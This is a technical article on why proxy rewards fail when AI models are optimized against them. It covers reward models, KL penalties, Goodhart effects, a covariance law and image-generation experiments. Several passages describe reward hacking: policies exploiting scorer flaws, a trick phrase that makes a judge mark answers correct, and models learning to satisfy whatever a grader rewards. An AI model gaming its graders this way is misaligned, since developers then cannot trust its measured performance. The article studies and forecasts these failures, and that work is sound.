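# How individual proxy rewards fail when optimized, and how validity testing could reveal it beforehand

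## Proxy rewards and what it means for one to fail in its own way

A proxy reward is a score that developers train an AI model to raise because they cannot directly measure what they want, such as how helpful an answer is or how good a picture looks. The score may come from a neural network fitted to people's choices, a language model with marking instructions, or a program that checks the final answer. All of these are imperfect, and hard training against any of them tends to bring out its imperfections, but the resulting failures can differ. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots on two reward models that had each picked the better of two answers in 79.8 percent of test pairs. Chatbots trained on one reward model invented details in nearly every probe about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, while those trained on the other left most factual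 questions unanswered.

### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first ChatGPT, starts from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and fit that number to the annotators' choices, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The result is a reward model. The fitting rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

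P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With a = 2 and b = 1, the formula gives 0.73. If the annotator preferred A, the training loss on that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and the next update raises b relative to a. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The comparisons also don't record why an answer was preferred. If the preferred answers in the data happen to be longer or have more bullet points, rewarding those features lowers the loss just as rewarding accuracy does.

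An LLM judge needs no such fitting. Developers give an existing language model a prompt that explains how to grade, often with a rubric. In one influential prompt, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must not favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and must choose one of the two answers or declare a tie. A judge can also produce graded scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes" would give a reward of 0.75.

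A rule-based reward is a fixed program that compares the final number with a stored answer, or runs unit tests on code, and typically returns 1 or 0. Developers use such rewards mostly in mathematics and programming, where correctness can be tested mechanically. The check covers only the outcome, so a lucky guess earns the same score as a sound derivation if both end in the same number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out this limitation in rewards that people often assume nobody can game.

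### How a model climbs a score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model, called the policy, which defines a distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. In each of hundreds or thousands of rounds, the policy generates answers, the reward scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

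Researchers measure how far either method has moved the policy by the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting one. To compute it, they divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the new policy's outputs. Suppose a policy used to write one answer in ten as a list and now does so half the time, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n whatever the reward, so picking the best of 256 answers gives at most about 4.5 nats.

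Most reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a charge for this movement, the KL penalty. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where the weight β sets the price of moving. At β = 0.1 the switch to lists costs 0.051 points, and it pays only if it lifts the average reward by more than that. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: take the old probability of each output, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times likelier relative to its rival than it was before. (A law relating each feature's change to its covariance with the reward follows from this form.) The charge depends on how far the policy has gone and is the same for an improvement as for a defect of equal size, so it limits the damage from a bad reward without steering away from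 it.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curve

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In machine learning the pressure is optimization, and the typical result is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may raise its score as much on new prompts as on old ones, even though the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

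Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the effect its standard picture. Human grading at every stage would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

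- best-of-n: d × (α − β₁d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β₁ log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β₁, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, governs the decline. Both take different values for the two methods. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β₁ = 0.25 under best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results.

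Noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. Selecting on such noise makes optimization less efficient but never lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart effect in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, in which the policy moves to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but worse at lengths beyond it. The classification also includes a causal kind, in which length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, so adding length alone doesn't improve an answer. In the adversarial kind, the policy actively manipulates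 the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not remove it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the role of data. The highest achievable gold gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the paper's theoretical ceiling by only about 40 percent in the simplest case. The gold score does not always fall. In the main experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, which used a KL penalty, it flattened out while the proxy score kept rising, and a clearer drop appeared only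 in an exploratory run with a looser penalty.

All these curves have a single vertical axis, which limits what they can show about the contrast between inventing and evading. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal loss on test pairs would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak evidence for it. The guess may be right about how much quality survives, but it doesn't address which kind of quality is lost.

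### Failure signatures

Describing the kind of damage takes more than one number. Choose a list of measurable features of an output, such as length, formatting, expressed confidence or colour saturation, and add the dimensions of quality that matter, such as factual accuracy. Measure the average of each before optimization and again afterwards. For a reward r this gives a vector of changes, one entry for each feature or dimension:

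s(r) = (change in feature 1, change in feature 2, ..., change in feature k)

Dividing each entry by that feature's standard deviation among the starting outputs puts the entries on a common scale. The failure signature of r is the unwanted part of this vector. People decide which part is unwanted, since longer answers may be padding in one application and useful detail in another. The vector also depends on the starting policy, the penalty and the length of training, so two rewards are comparable only when those are the same.

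Image generation offers a clear case because some of the failures are visible. Hong and colleagues trained one image model, Janus-Pro, separately on several rewards. HPS predicts which picture people will prefer. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks that the things named in the prompt are present. ORM, a fine-tuned model, judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

| Feature or dimension | Trained on HPS | Trained on Grounding DINO or ORM |
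|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | rises | falls |
| Objects match the prompt | worse | better |
| Colour | oversaturated | no comparable shift reported |
| Composition | vivid backgrounds | simple scenes around one object |
| Duplicated limbs, warped objects | frequent | frequent |

The structural artifacts in the last row appeared under every reward, including a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO, so they are little evidence of how any one reward fails. Hong and colleagues call this a universal failure and traced it to a shared weakness in detecting flawed images. On 202 pairs of a clean image and a flawed one, HPS scored the clean image higher in 108, close to chance, while Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than two thirds of the pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards they tried, scored the clean image higher in only 133. One way to separate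 shared damage from damage specific to each reward is to average the vectors over all the rewards in a comparison, treat the average as the shared part, and subtract it from each reward's vector. The split depends on which rewards are compared. For example, a change that looks universal across three preference models may turn out to be specific to preference models when a rule-based reward is added.

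The table's entries are less certain than they look. The observations about colour and composition come from inspecting pictures. Even a measured effect can reverse under a different measure. HPS training lowered the prompt-matching scores tracked during training, but on a separate benchmark, WISE, an HPS-trained model scored 0.296 for consistency with the prompt, against 0.242 for the model without HPS training. Different prompts or a different stopping point could explain the disagreement between the two results.

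The literature has no settled name for a failure signature. Hong and co-authors write of reward-specific biases and hacking behaviours. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward tampering and other overlapping terms, most of which name the general phenomenon rather than the pattern specific to one reward. Wang, Du and colleagues borrow from economics and speak of a reward model's prices. The price of a feature is how much the score falls when someone removes only that feature from the output. Prices are properties of the reward, and anyone can measure them on a fixed set of texts in an afternoon. Because a signature is a property of the trained policy, a feature with a high price would not appear in it if the policy never learned to produce that feature.

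### What a score is supposed to measure

Psychometrics, the science of building and validating tests, has dealt for decades with scores that stand in for something unobservable, called a construct. Examples are mathematical ability, anxiety and, here, the helpfulness of an answer. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two major threats to reading a score as a measure of its construct. The test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something outside the construct may affect the score (construct-irrelevant variance).

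A school history exam that asks only for dates underrepresents historical understanding. If its questions are written in dense, difficult prose, weak readers lose marks for a reason unrelated to history, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. If the longest of the four options is usually the right one, a pupil who has noticed this gains marks without knowing any history. This is construct-irrelevant easiness, the most worrying form in a reward, because optimization favors whatever raises the score, even if it is unrelated to what the reward is meant to measure.

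Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment. The image rewards show both. HPS scores depend on colour saturation, which is mostly irrelevant to whether a picture is good, and barely depend on whether a tennis racket has the right shape, which is relevant. What counts as irrelevant is open to argument, though. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a legitimate part of a broader construct. It is similarly debatable whether length and formatting are part of the quality of a chatbot's answer.

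AI researchers have begun to use these ideas to evaluate finished models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, proposes applying the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results. Applying these ideas to a reward before training starts is more demanding, and whether it can work depends on three questions.

The first question is whether different rewards have distinct failure signatures. They do not if the same policy, trained on the same prompts, changes in much the same way under every reward, or if repeated runs of one reward vary as much as runs of different rewards. The second is whether anyone can predict these signatures from a reward's behaviour on a fixed set of existing outputs, the audit distribution. That behaviour would have to carry over to the outputs a policy produces after optimization, and the extremal Goodhart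 effect is a reason to doubt that it does. The third is whether validity testing can find the signatures early and cheaply enough, and with few enough false alarms, that a developer would change the reward before paying for a large training run.

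## Theory: why a reward should damage some dimensions and not others

Mathematically, we should expect different rewards to have different failure signatures. Training under a KL penalty reweights answers that the policy could already give, so a feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, even if it doesn't cause the high scores. A short derivation gives a formula for the whole vector of feature changes.

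### The covariance law

For a single prompt, with π₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the starting policy, the best policy under the KL penalty is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the best, insert it into the KL divergence of any policy π from π* and rearrange:

average reward − β × KL(π from π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π from π*)

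Training maximizes the left side. On the right, β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Now let t stand for 1/β, so that t = 0 is the starting policy and a larger t means harder optimization. The average of a feature f under π* is the sum of f × π₀ × e^(tr) over all answers, divided by Z. Differentiating with respect to t gives

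rate of change of average f = average(f × r) − average(f) × average(r) = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score above average, and negative if they tend to score below. While t is small, the covariance stays close to its value under the starting policy, so to first order

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

The reweighting happens separately for each prompt, so only variation among answers to the same prompt matters. If coding questions get longer answers and higher scores than trivia questions, the resulting correlation between length and score has no effect, because training doesn't change which questions the policy receives.

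The approximation is close when β is large but fails when β is small. If a policy writes 10 percent of its answers as lists, and the reward is 1 for a list and 0 otherwise, the covariance of "is a list" with the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At β = 2, the approximation gives 14.5 percent lists, and the exact answer is 15.5 percent. At β = 0.5, it gives 28 percent, and the exact answer is 45 percent. At β = 0.05, it gives 190 percent, which is impossible.

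A law of this form also holds before the policy reaches the optimum. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single small update, which multiplies each probability by e^(η × reward) for a learning rate η, moves a feature by about η × Cov(f, r). Early in training, the constant in front of the covariance is therefore the learning rate times the number of steps and does not depend on β. Later the penalty limits further change, and the constant levels off at 1/β. In both phases the constant is the same for every feature, so at this level of approximation a stronger penalty shrinks a failure signature without changing its direction.

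The same covariance appears in evolutionary biology. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derived it for language models. For each answer, let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of f is the old average of ω × f, and the old average of ω is 1, so the average of f changes by exactly Cov(ω, f). (A second term appears if the trait's value for a given answer also changes, as it can when researchers measure the trait from a model's internal activations.) The equation follows from the definition of ω, which is known only after the update. Using it to predict the change beforehand requires the further assumption that ω rises in proportion to the reward.

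Soubki and colleagues use the word "hitchhiking" for the spread of a trait that the reward does not target, and they produced it in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggestion, and training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. A random guess among the four options is right only a quarter of the time, so following suggestions during training was correlated with being correct. The answer checker made no mistakes, so a reward can have a damaging side effect even when every score is correct.

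### Three features and two rewards

The law is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that answers vary in length, formatting and hedging (phrases such as "this may depend on"), and that each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so that covariances equal correlations. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with formatting, since longer answers have more room for headings, and of 0.3 with hedging. Formatting and hedging are uncorrelated. One reward pays a point for each unit of formatting, and the other deducts a point for each unit of length. The changes, up to the common constant, are:

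| Reward | Length | Formatting | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 for formatting | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Deducts 1 for length | −1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Does both | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The length penalty reduces hedging, even though the reward does not score it, because longer answers contained more of the caveats. If those caveats were accurate warnings, making the policy briefer has also made it overconfident. A developer who notices that the formatting reward lengthens answers could add a penalty of 0.5 per unit of length. Length then stays constant, but formatting still rises by 0.75 and hedging falls by 0.15, so the penalty has replaced a bias toward length with a bias against hedging.

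This arithmetic treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, but real reward models are not that simple. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text from chatbot answers, the score fell by 0.174 standard deviations. Deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. A reward can also vary with features that nobody has listed. Unlike a list of weights, the covariance with the whole score includes both effects, and it predicted the outcomes of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' training runs better.

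The same law applies to each dimension of quality. The gold score g changes at the rate Cov(g, r), while the proxy changes at the rate Cov(r, r), its own variance, which is never negative. So the proxy never falls along this path, but the gold score peaks where its covariance with the proxy changes from positive to negative. This change of sign corresponds to the rise and fall in gold score that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. The covariance need not change sign at the same point for every dimension of quality. Accuracy may already be falling while readability is still improving, and the order may be reversed under another reward.

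In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans treats training on human feedback as the same exponential reweighting and argues that it has a drawback even when the reward is accurate. The reweighting helps when the objective is stable and correct, but when users' aims differ or change, concentrating the model on one fixed weighting of those aims makes it less adaptable.

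### Attributes that the reward leaves out

An older argument from economics leads to the blunter prediction that whatever the measure omits will get worse. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employee divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on the others, then tying pay more closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose salary depends on test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than pay tied to an incomplete measure.

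*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the idea to AI. In its model, people value every attribute of the world, limited resources mean that more of one attribute leaves less for the others, and the proxy includes only some attributes. Optimizing the proxy then drives each omitted attribute towards its minimum. Suppose an answer devotes a share a of its space to explanation and the remaining share b to caveats, and its true value is √a + √b. At a = 0.2, the value is 1.34. Optimizing a proxy that measures explanation perfectly but ignores caveats increases a. The true value follows the overoptimization curve again, rising to 1.41 at an even split and then falling to 1.00 when no caveats are left.

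These assumptions often fail for language models. The constraint may not bind. A half-trained model gives some answers that are good in most respects and some that are bad in most, so accuracy and clarity go together, and a reward for clarity also selects for accuracy. The scarcity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume shows up as a negative covariance between attributes only when the policy nears the limit of its ability or permitted length, where trade-offs appear. People also don't want more of every attribute. Length and hedging each have a best amount, so reducing them may be an improvement. A KL penalty or an early stop keeps the policy away from the extreme point that the theorem describes. Finally, a learned reward model seldom ignores an attribute completely and is more likely to give it the wrong weight.

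The hitchhiking experiment contradicts the blunt version of the omission argument, that omitted traits decline, because deference to suggestions was omitted and increased. The argument is most useful for identifying attributes at risk, which are those that compete with a rewarded attribute for the same limited space or effort. Unlike the covariances, it cannot rank omitted attributes by how soon they will decline.

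Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of this worry, in which an agent knows its environment well and fully maximizes a fixed reward on outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any such reward leads to catastrophe. With this agent, the designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in this model. A robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. If this is right, the differences between signatures matter most at moderate levels of optimization, because nearly every reward is disastrous at the extreme.

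### What each kind of Goodhart effect would look like

Together with the covariance law, each cause in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects implies a different pattern of symptoms.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on independent noise, which wastes optimization without lowering quality. Noise that is independent of every feature does not change any feature's covariance with the reward, so the reward has no failure signature: at a given β, the features move, to first order, exactly as they would under the true reward.

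In the causal variant, a feature correlated with quality in the training data without causing it. Optimization should then increase the feature without improving quality, so that longer answers, for example, are no longer the more informative ones. This may start late. While the policy only chooses among answers it would have written anyway, longer answers still contain more information, because the answers in that pool are long when there is more to report. The damage starts once padding is common enough in the pool for the reward to select it too.

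With extremal effects, early results should look good, and quality should then fall when some feature leaves the range covered by the reward model's training data. Where it falls depends on that range, so two reward models with the same architecture but different training data could fail in different places.

An adversarial failure, in which the policy manipulates the measure itself, would change few features of the output. The proxy score might jump while length, formatting and tone barely change, because the whole gain comes from one trick, such as a phrase that makes a judge rate an answer as correct. A fixed list of features is likely to miss that trick. Covariances measured before training can point to the feature behind a causal failure, but extremal and adversarial failures depend on outputs that the starting policy rarely or never produces.

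### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Not every wrong score causes damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the family of methods that most reinforcement learning of language models uses. In their simplest case, the logit of an output, the number that the policy converts into a probability, grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

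The term in brackets is the output's advantage. An output gains when its reward is above the current average, and it gains faster the more common it already is. The exponential reweighting behind the covariance law does not favor common outputs in this way. Where common outputs do gain faster, the starting policy matters even more than the law implies.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer has 0.5 and 30 percent, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.16. Each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the best one, so an accurate reward initially pushes the mediocre answer up twelve times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that this attraction to mediocre answers can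 stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A faulty reward that gave the mediocre answer 0 would help here, because the average would drop to 0.01, the mediocre answer's logit would start to shrink, and the best answer's would grow at 0.0099.

Two kinds of error are benign. An output whose wrong score is below the starting average generally gains no probability, so nothing is lost unless it was the best output. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also make little difference. This second guarantee weakens quickly with training, because the proof requires the starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. If the training time, the size of the score error and the size of the largest feature vector are all set to 1 for illustration, keeping the two trained policies within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance (which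 runs from 0 to 1) requires a starting probability below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to about four in a hundred billion.

The harmful errors have two levels of severity. If a bad output gets a top score, training moves the policy towards it and provides no incentive to move away, which is the familiar kind of reward hacking. If a bad output gets a middling score, the policy may produce it for a while before moving on to better outputs. In theory this only delays training, but if the run stops during the delay, the resulting model has the flaws of the middling output. To an outside observer, the two cases could look the same.

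The analysis covers one prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, so it applies to large networks only by analogy. Work by Shang and colleagues gives the analogy some support. They built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm, and these usually correlated better than plain accuracy with a model's performance after training, although the correlation could still be weak. They also found that partial credit for partly correct answers can hurt when the starting policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

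The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a growth rule of the same form. A behaviour that occurs in a fraction π of the sampled answers, with average advantage A, gains log-weight in proportion to π × A in each batch. The model's developers found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning helped predict its course, and that adding its advantage under the reward made the prediction more accurate. They fitted the learning constant on a single run and reused it for others. The research group Geodesic explores the same dependence in *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*. One of the main ideas there is that behaviours already common at the start become even more common.

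### Weights, selection and prompts

The method of optimization also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: training the weights, selecting among samples as in best-of-n, and rewriting the prompt sent to the model with every request. All three can exploit the same flaw. If a scorer overvalues length, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest sample, and a prompt optimizer adds an instruction to elaborate.

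Best-of-n and exponential reweighting exploit different flaws in a reward. Best-of-n can return only answers that the starting policy samples, and it uses only the ranking of their scores, so the size of the winning margin doesn't matter. Exponential reweighting responds to the size of the score. Suppose an exploit occurs once in 1,000 answers and scores 10, while all other answers score 0.5. At β = 1, the reweighted policy uses the exploit 93 percent of the time, and best-of-16 uses it 1.6 percent of the time. Now suppose the flaw occurs in a fifth of answers and scores 0.6, while the others still score 0.5. The reweighted policy uses it 22 percent of the time, and best-of-16 uses it 97 percent of the time. A best-of-n test may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how much training against the same reward would exploit a flaw.

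Prompt optimization produces instructions that anyone can read and developers can undo, but a single added line may change behaviour on every later request in ways that are hard to anticipate. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

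Optimizing an imperfect proxy can also produce curves other than the one that rises and falls. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but harmless, because it ranks them all correctly. Wahi draws on Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of selection among samples, in which the true reward can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviours that optimization favours. Distance from the starting policy is an unreliable guide, since a policy can move far in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move only slightly and land on an exploit.

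### Strategies that work in every environment

Developers usually train one model on many tasks, with a different reward for each, so the signatures of the individual rewards may no longer be separate. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

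If training cycles through 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gains one unit of log-weight per round, while a general strategy that gains a tenth of a unit in every environment gains ten. If training used only the trick's environment, the trick would gain ten times as much as the general strategy. The general strategy comes out ahead across the 100 environments only if an update in one environment also strengthens it in the others.

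*Physics of RL*, an online post with a separate toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. However, a strategy can generalize well without being reward-seeking, as a commenter on the post pointed out using the example of arithmetic.

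A model that has learned to satisfy whichever grader it faces could show one reward's failure signature on one task and another's on the next. Its most important change would be the habit of working out what the grader rewards. That habit would come from training on the whole mixture of rewards, so no test of the individual rewards would reveal it.

### When the forecast expires

Under the covariance law, a reward's signature depends on the starting policy as well as the reward. In the invented example, a length penalty reduced hedging because longer answers hedged more. If another policy's longer answers hedged less, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and hedging, the same penalty would increase hedging by 0.3. An audit finding that "this reward discourages caveats" can therefore be correct for one model and wrong for its successor.

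The forecast also becomes less accurate as training proceeds. The exact change in a feature is the sum of the covariances along the path from the starting policy to the final one, and the first-order formula uses only the first of them. Later covariances can differ from the first. For example, lists can't become more common once every answer is a list, and a feature that used to accompany good scores may no longer do so among the answers that remain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts of features such as length stayed accurate for 200 training steps. They also ranked reward changes by the gap each would produce between proxy and gold score, and that ranking was right for about 30 steps but had reversed by step 200.

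The forecast also misses behaviours that never appear in the sample, because a feature that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 3,200 has about a 73 percent chance of containing no example of it, even though training may draw millions of answers and find it repeatedly. Recomputing the covariances on samples from partway through a run would update the forecast, but only after the developer has paid for part of the run.

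## Training the same model on different learned rewards

Researchers can test whether different rewards fail in distinct ways by training copies of one model on the same prompts and changing only the reward. Any difference between the trained copies comes from the reward or from chance. Hong and colleagues did this with several rewards for image generation, and Wang, Du and colleagues did it with two chatbot reward models of equal accuracy. Smaller comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover other image rewards and rewards that grade each step of a mathematical solution.

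### Four rewards for one image model

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM separately, and on HPS and Grounding DINO combined. Throughout training, they tracked eight automatic scores, including the rewards themselves. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but under HPS the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Each reward mostly raised the scores that resemble it, at the expense of others. Training on HPS made the pictures vivid but less faithful to the prompt, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM made them plainer and more faithful. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward, even HPS, although both are versions of the image-text model CLIP fitted to people's choices between pictures. Optimizing a policy for one score can therefore fail to raise another score with the same purpose.

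The combined reward produced steadier, more moderate gains on both sides. But most of the gain still came from HPS, and the pictures stayed oversaturated.

Distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under all four rewards. The full results of Hong and colleagues' test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed images help to explain why. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

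| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy here for different reasons. Grounding DINO rarely scores the two images differently, but when it does, it ranks the clean one higher in 46 of 59 cases. HPS always scores them differently but ranks the clean one higher only about half the time. Aesthetic Score ranked the flawed image higher more often than the clean one, and a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. If the pairs are typical, training on Aesthetic Score could add artifacts.

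By the covariance law, training on a reward whose score doesn't depend on artifacts should leave their frequency roughly unchanged. This may have happened with the existing rewards. Scores from ArtifactReward, the researchers' own artifact detector, did not meaningfully improve during training on any of them, and a separate measure of faithfulness moved only slightly, from 0.764 to between 0.756 and 0.784 in the smaller of the two Janus-Pro models. The artifacts may therefore be defects that Janus-Pro already had and that none of these rewards fixed. If so, they are not part of any reward's failure signature, which includes only changes during training.

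Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by changing only its prompt. The first prompt asked whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. In each round, an automatic procedure collected labelled images that the current prompts misjudged, used a language model to describe the errors and rewrite the prompts, and kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. The final prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style. The process used only about 200 labelled examples. If those examples overlap with the diagnostic pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 overstates how well ArtifactReward would do on new images.

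### Outside scores that rose

The results on WISE, a benchmark on which the language model GPT-4o rates the pictures, look much better than the visible damage would suggest. The table shows how each trained model changed from the untrained version, for Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
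|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Grounding DINO | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| ORM | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

In the smaller model, every score rose under every reward, even realism, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimizing rewards damages pictures. In the larger 7B model, realism fell under HPS and Grounding DINO. The models likely differed because the smaller one started with a realism score of only 0.355, so almost any training on pictures that match their prompts improved it enough to outweigh the damage. The 7B model started at 0.547 and had less room to improve.

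The differences between rewards were more consistent across model sizes than the changes from the starting point. At both sizes, HPS raised aesthetics most, followed by ORM and then Grounding DINO. From the 1B results alone, a developer would have concluded that HPS improves realism, but would still have learned correctly that it favours aesthetics over realism. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave better results than the average of the two used separately, and on the 7B model the combination beat both on all three dimensions.

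Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward increased realism in every configuration. When it was added to HPS on the 7B model, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the untrained model, while aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward are both general vision-language models and could make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than human ratings would be. The tables list one score per reward, with no measure of variation across repeated runs, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret.

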